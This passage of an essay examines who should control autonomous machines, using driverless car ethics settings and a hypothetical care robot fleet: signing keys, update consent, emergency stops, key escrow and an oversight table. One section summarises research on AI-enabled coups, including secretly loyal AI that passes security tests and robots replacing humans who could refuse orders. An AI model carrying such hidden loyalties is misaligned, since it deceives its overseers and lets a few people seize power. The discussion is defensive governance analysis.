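Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, asked 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan which kind of car they would buy. Only 23.4% of the British and 15.6% of the Japanese respondents chose one that always saved its occupants. When they imagined a young relative who was often a passenger, the figures rose to 57% and 40.2%. Participants in a representative German survey by Krügel were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. The prisoner's dilemma may therefore be milder than the model suggests, although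 survey respondents don't face the risks they say they would accept.

Takaguchi and colleagues also found a possible drawback to mandatory settings. At first, 74% of the British respondents said they were likely to buy a driverless car, but only 47% said this if every car had to save its occupants first. In Japan, the share fell from 82% to 60% if every car had to put pedestrians first. Such rules could lead to more deaths if they kept people in ordinary cars.

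The effect could be large. Suppose that 100 people a year would die on roads with only human drivers, and that switching to driverless cars prevents 90% of the deaths. About 33 people a year would die if 74% of cars were driverless, and about 58 if 47% were. Even if personal settings increased the deaths from driverless cars by half, as in the three-person example, the 33 deaths would rise only to 37.

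But the 74% comes from a question that didn't mention ethics settings, and nobody asked respondents directly how likely they were to buy a car that offered a choice. People who reject a hypothetical car may also accept a real one that is cheap and safe. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that governments could allow personal settings at first and require a single setting once few human drivers are left. Strict limits might also discourage people from using care robots. The daughter might go back to lifting her father by herself and hurt them both.

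Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting. In his view, a passenger who sets his car to sacrifice strangers uses them merely as a means to his own survival, and a state that orders cars to sacrifice the few for the many does the same. He would give cars no rule for choosing one life over another. That is hard to do because, as Krügel argues, self-driving cars distribute risk even in ordinary traffic, and simply braking doesn't avoid the problem. A car that passes close to a cyclist to keep away from an oncoming lorry moves some of the risk to the cyclist. The care robot's grip limit also distributes risk, since a stronger grip makes the robot less likely to drop a saucepan but more likely to break someone's finger.

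### Which limits need to be common

Researchers have also applied the question to other machines. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) includes ethics settings in a review of connected devices, and Bodenschatz's *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (2025) covers autonomous systems in general.

The prisoner's dilemma applies to only some of the limits on care robots. Suppose the father lives in sheltered housing where 40 robots share a corridor. A robot that never gives way reaches its owner sooner, as long as the others do give way. If all the owners choose that setting, the robots block the corridor and may knock somebody over. The residents need one rule for all the robots, and each resident benefits from it.

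The lifting limit is different, because the neighbours have no new reason to raise theirs when the daughter raises hers. A heavier lift could injure the nurse, which may still be a good reason to restrict the daughter. But the owner could address that risk to a bystander with a test or insurance instead of a uniform limit.

The argument for common limits also doesn't support letting each manufacturer set its own. Contissa and colleagues expect manufacturers to program cars to favour the passenger, because the passenger chooses which car to buy or rent. Care robot makers would have a similar reason to favour the customer's father over his neighbours.

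### Control in few hands

A limit shared by all machines gives power to whoever can change it in all of them at once. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines an extreme case, in which a few people use AI to take over a state. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, but robots and AI systems loyal to one leader could replace those people. A developer could also build secretly loyal AI that passes security tests, or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves.

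Their scenarios require AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyberattacks, and a fleet of care robots would have little military use. Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the notes to an interview with Davidson, puts the chance of such a coup at 10% over the next 30 years. That figure is a personal judgement that can't be checked against a record of similar events. But their basic point applies to any large fleet. If one person can send an update that every robot installs, no human along the way can refuse.

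Davidson and colleagues want to divide power among several independent parties rather than give everyone full control, and to keep unauthorised people from accessing AI models that lack guardrails. They recommend that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and have security that even their own senior executives can't bypass. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

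For the care robot, this would mean that the manufacturer's chief executive couldn't order a secret update without approval from someone outside the company. But if that person worked for a government ministry, the government would gain influence over a machine in the father's bedroom, and heads of state are among the people Davidson and colleagues worry about. The outside examiner should therefore be independent of both the manufacturer and the government.

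### A fleet of 100,000 robots

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 100,000 care robots, all of which accept updates signed with a single key. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone steals the key, which would put every robot at risk, then central control puts an average of 100 robots at risk per year. If 2% of owners unlock their robots, and 1% of the unlocked robots become dangerous each year, then unlocking makes 20 robots dangerous per year.

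The average of 100 is misleading, because in any given year the number is either zero or 100,000. Over ten years, there is a 99% chance that nobody steals the key, while the unlocked robots would produce about 200 dangerous cases. An official who looked only at past accidents would almost always conclude that owners were the problem.

The two dangers also differ in how well other people can respond. If one in ten dangerous robots injures someone, the unlocked robots would injure about two people a year, whom any hospital could treat. An attack using the stolen key could injure 10,000 people in one night, and thousands more might be stuck in bed because their robots were no longer safe to use.

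Fairly modest changes to the assumptions reverse the ranking.

| Assumption | Robots at risk from a stolen key, yearly average | Dangerous unlocked robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 20 |
| The yearly chance of theft is 0.01% | 10 | 20 |
| The manufacturer stops the thief after 10% of the robots | 10 | 20 |
| 20% of owners unlock their robots | 100 | 200 |
| 10% of unlocked robots become dangerous | 100 | 200 |

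Owners' changes may also cause many robots to fail at once. If 1,500 of the 2,000 owners install the same popular program and it has a fault, all 1,500 robots could fail on the same day. Counting dangerous robots leaves out the benefits of the changes. In the original example, 1,980 of the 2,000 unlocked robots don't become dangerous in a given year, and some of them may be lifting people out of bed whom they couldn't have lifted under the standard limit.

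Letting owners unlock their robots would raise the yearly total in the first row, although 20 is less than 100. Even if the 2,000 unlocked robots no longer accept the manufacturer's key, the other 98,000 still do, so the total would be 98 + 20 = 118, compared with 100 if no robots were unlocked. The case for unlocking has to come from what owners gain by it, and the manufacturer has to reduce the danger of a stolen key in some other way.

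The manufacturer could divide the fleet into ten groups with a separate key for each. If each key is as hard to steal as a single fleet-wide key and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least one rises to about 1% a year, but each theft exposes only 10,000 robots. The average number of robots exposed is still 100 a year, but losing control of the whole fleet becomes much less likely. This works only if the manufacturer stores the keys separately, since a thief who broke into a shared vault could take all ten.

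### A stop for everyone and a visible unlock

The emergency stop is the easiest power to divide. Anyone may use it, and nobody may run the robot without one, though a technician must be able to replace a broken button. The stop has its own circuit, so neither the owner's programs nor the manufacturer's updates can affect it.

This arrangement fails if people press the button for bad reasons. The father may stop the robot every night because its footsteps frighten him, and then have no help getting to the toilet. After a few nights, the daughter may tape a plastic cup over the button, as factory operators bypass safety guards that get in their way. The manufacturer can reduce her incentive by making mistaken stops less disruptive. The robot could keep hold of anyone it was lifting, send her a message, and let someone in the room restart it easily. It shouldn't allow remote restarts, because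 a person elsewhere may not see that someone's hand is caught in its arm.

With a recorded unlock, the owner can change the robot's software, but the robot records the change. The owner confirms the unlock at the robot itself. A light on its body then changes from green to amber, and a small chip records the date and the new software's hash. Neither the owner nor the manufacturer must be able to control the chip, because either could then turn the light green again.

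The light warns the nurse but doesn't protect her. She may not be free to refuse the visit, and if a third of her patients have robots showing an amber light, she will probably stop noticing it. As with attestation, the manufacturer could also use the record as an excuse to refuse repairs.

But a record makes insurance possible. Contissa and colleagues also discuss insurance for passengers who choose an egoistic setting. With the figures from the fleet, an unlocked robot has a 1% chance per year of becoming dangerous, and a dangerous robot has a 10% chance of injuring someone. If an injury costs 50,000 euros on average, the insurer should charge about 50 euros a year plus its own costs. The daughter would then pay for the risk she creates, and the nurse would have a solvent insurer to claim from. Real insurers would have to guess at first, because nobody has published the accident figures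 they need.

### Updates that the owner can refuse

If updates need the owner's consent, the manufacturer writes and signs the new software, but the robot doesn't install it until the daughter agrees. Yarbo has similarly promised to give remote help only to owners who ask for it. The daughter should see a short description of what will change and be able to go back to the previous version if her father hates the new one.

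Requiring owners to approve updates also slows down a thief who has the signing key. If all 100,000 robots install updates automatically, he could control them all by morning. If owners have to agree and 10% do so on the first day, he controls 10,000 when the first complaints come in, and the manufacturer can warn the other owners. But consent slows real fixes just as much. If the manufacturer sends an urgent fix for a flaw that lets strangers move the arms, 90,000 robots still have the flaw after the first day.

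An exception to let the robot install urgent safety fixes without the owner's approval would help, provided both the manufacturer and an outside examiner had signed them. A thief would then need both signing keys to misuse this exception. If each key has a 0.1% yearly chance of theft and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is one in a million. The thefts may well not be independent, because both organisations might protect their keys with the same faulty software. If one theft in ten exposed the other key too, the chance would be closer to one in 10,000.

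The manufacturer will be tempted to bundle an unpopular change with an urgent fix, so the examiner should refuse to sign mixed packages. Many owners will also agree to ordinary updates without reading anything. An owner can freely refuse an update only if the manufacturer keeps the old version, and any server it depends on, working for a reasonable time, perhaps two years.

### A second person for dangerous changes

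The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a "responsibility advisor" for armed robots. It requires people who authorise lethal force or override the robot's ethical limits to explicitly accept responsibility. Designers of care robots could adopt this idea and also require a second person to approve dangerous changes.

Suppose the daughter wants to raise the lifting limit from 120 to 130 kilograms. The robot displays the main risks, and she accepts responsibility under her own name. A qualified technician then tests the robot with weights and approves the change with a separate code. The robot records both approvals. Either person can cancel the increase alone, because it should be easier to restore the tested limit of 120 kilograms than to exceed it.

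The second approval is useful only if the second person checks the change. Suppose the daughter and the technician would each notice four out of five bad changes. If they judge independently, 4% of the bad changes get through, compared with 20% if the daughter decides alone. If the technician signs whatever she asks for, 20% still get through.

A technician might also refuse everything, since he gets the blame if something goes wrong and gains little by approving. If only the manufacturer's staff could give the second approval, the company would have a veto and could use it to sell a stronger model. The daughter should be able to choose among several qualified people, as she can with car mechanics.

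### A key for when the company is gone

Moxie's owners got a replacement for the manufacturer's servers because some of its employees were willing to build one at the last minute. A manufacturer could arrange this in advance by depositing its signing key with a third party, which would release the key when support ended.

But a second copy of the key gives thieves a second target. If the custodian is as careful as the manufacturer, the yearly chance of theft roughly doubles to 0.2%, and the average number of robots at risk rises from 100 to 200.

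The manufacturer can avoid most of this by splitting the key among several custodians. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. In simplified form, the manufacturer chooses a curve

y = k + ax + bx²,

where k is the key and a and b are random numbers. It gives each of five custodians one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore k, but curves with every possible value of k pass through any two points. (The real method uses arithmetic with remainders, so that two points reveal nothing at all.) If each custodian has a 1% yearly chance of losing its share to a thief, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least three do so in the same year is about one in 100,000. Two of the five can also go out of business without the key being lost.

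If the custodians publish the signing key, intruders can use it to sign software too. It would be safer to deposit an unlock program that the manufacturer has already signed instead. Each owner could run the program in person on her own robot to install a key of her choice, perhaps one belonging to a repair company or a group of volunteers. A thief could use the program only on robots he could physically reach, so it would be much less attractive to steal than the signing key.

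The contract also has to define when support has ended. A company that still exists may claim to support an old robot that it hasn't updated for three years, and a bankrupt company's administrator may object to any release of the software because they hope to sell it. Fixed conditions, such as a year without security updates or 30 days without a working server, would prevent some of these disputes. The manufacturer should pay the custodians in advance, because it may have no money left when owners need the custodians' help.

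### Who should hold which power over the care robot

The table gives one reasonable division for a robot that lifts people. The examiner is an independent body that checks the manufacturer's safety software.

| | Father (user) | Daughter (owner) | Nurse (bystander) | Manufacturer | Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, when present |
| Disable | Yes, while he can decide for himself | Yes, even from a distance | No | Only for a serious danger | Must agree before a mass disabling |
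| Change limits | Comfort settings | Alone within a tested range, otherwise with a second approval | Can lower them during a visit | Only through an update | Checks the tested range |
| Update | Has a say in changes to its character | Accepts, refuses or reverses most updates | No | Writes and signs updates | Also signs urgent safety fixes |
| Inspect | What the robot records about him | Settings and the log of changes | Current limits and any unlock | Fault data, with permission | Safety software and the log of changes |

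Everyone in the room can **stop** the robot, because any of them may be the first to notice a danger. The manufacturer isn't there and can't see what a sudden stop would do. Giving the father this control is the hardest choice to defend, because he might stop the robot in confusion and hurt himself. If that becomes a serious risk, his daughter may have to move the button out of his reach, provided his nurse can still get to it easily.

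The father should be able to disable the robot because he shouldn't have to live with a machine he doesn't want, and his daughter needs to be able to disable it after a theft. The nurse doesn't need the power to disable someone else's robot, because she can leave it stopped and call the daughter. The manufacturer may need that power because it may be the first to learn of a faulty battery. Requiring the examiner's agreement prevents a thief or a panicking manager from disabling thousands of robots at once, but batteries can catch fire while the examiner reads the evidence. To limit the delay, the manufacturer could disable up to 100 robots on its own, and the examiner would need someone on duty at night.

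**Change limits.** The father feels every movement, so he should choose the robot's speed and voice within the safe range. His daughter knows his needs better than the manufacturer does, and the tested range lets her respond to them without asking anyone. The nurse can make the robot slower or gentler while she works next to it, but her changes should end with her visit so that she doesn't accidentally leave him with a robot that can't lift him. The manufacturer has to make its changes through an update so that the daughter can see them. The examiner checks the range because the manufacturer might make it too narrow to sell a more expensive model. The nurse can still object that she never agreed to the daughter's choices, and the tests and insurance only partly address her objection.

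**Update.** The manufacturer understands the software best, and the daughter has to deal with a bad update. The father has a say because he may be attached to the robot's character. The nurse visits for an hour and has no good reason to choose its software. The examiner's signature allows urgent fixes without letting the manufacturer install whatever it wants. The main objection is that refusing an update can endanger other people, as with the Unitree flaw that let one hijacked robot take over others nearby. The daughter therefore can't have the right to refuse fixes for flaws like that one.

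**Inspect.** Each person sees what they need to protect themselves or do their job. The father can find out what the robot knows about him, the nurse can check how strong its grip is, and the daughter can see whether an update came before a fall. The manufacturer needs fault data to find defects, but not a recording of the bedroom. The examiner needs the safety software and the log to check anything. Privacy is the most serious difficulty, since even a list of faults may reveal when the father gets up at night. His daughter shouldn't see more of this information than he agrees to, even though she owns the robot.

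The table has no column for the robot. If the robot had interests of its own, the entries for updates would probably need to change first.

The arrangement depends heavily on the examiner, who has to be paid. An annual charge of five euros per robot would raise 500,000 euros from a manufacturer with 100,000 robots, enough for a small team of engineers. A manufacturer with 500 robots would raise only 2,500 euros, so small manufacturers would have to share an examiner. If manufacturers could choose their examiner, they might pick the most lenient one, so it would be safer for a public body to assign examiners.
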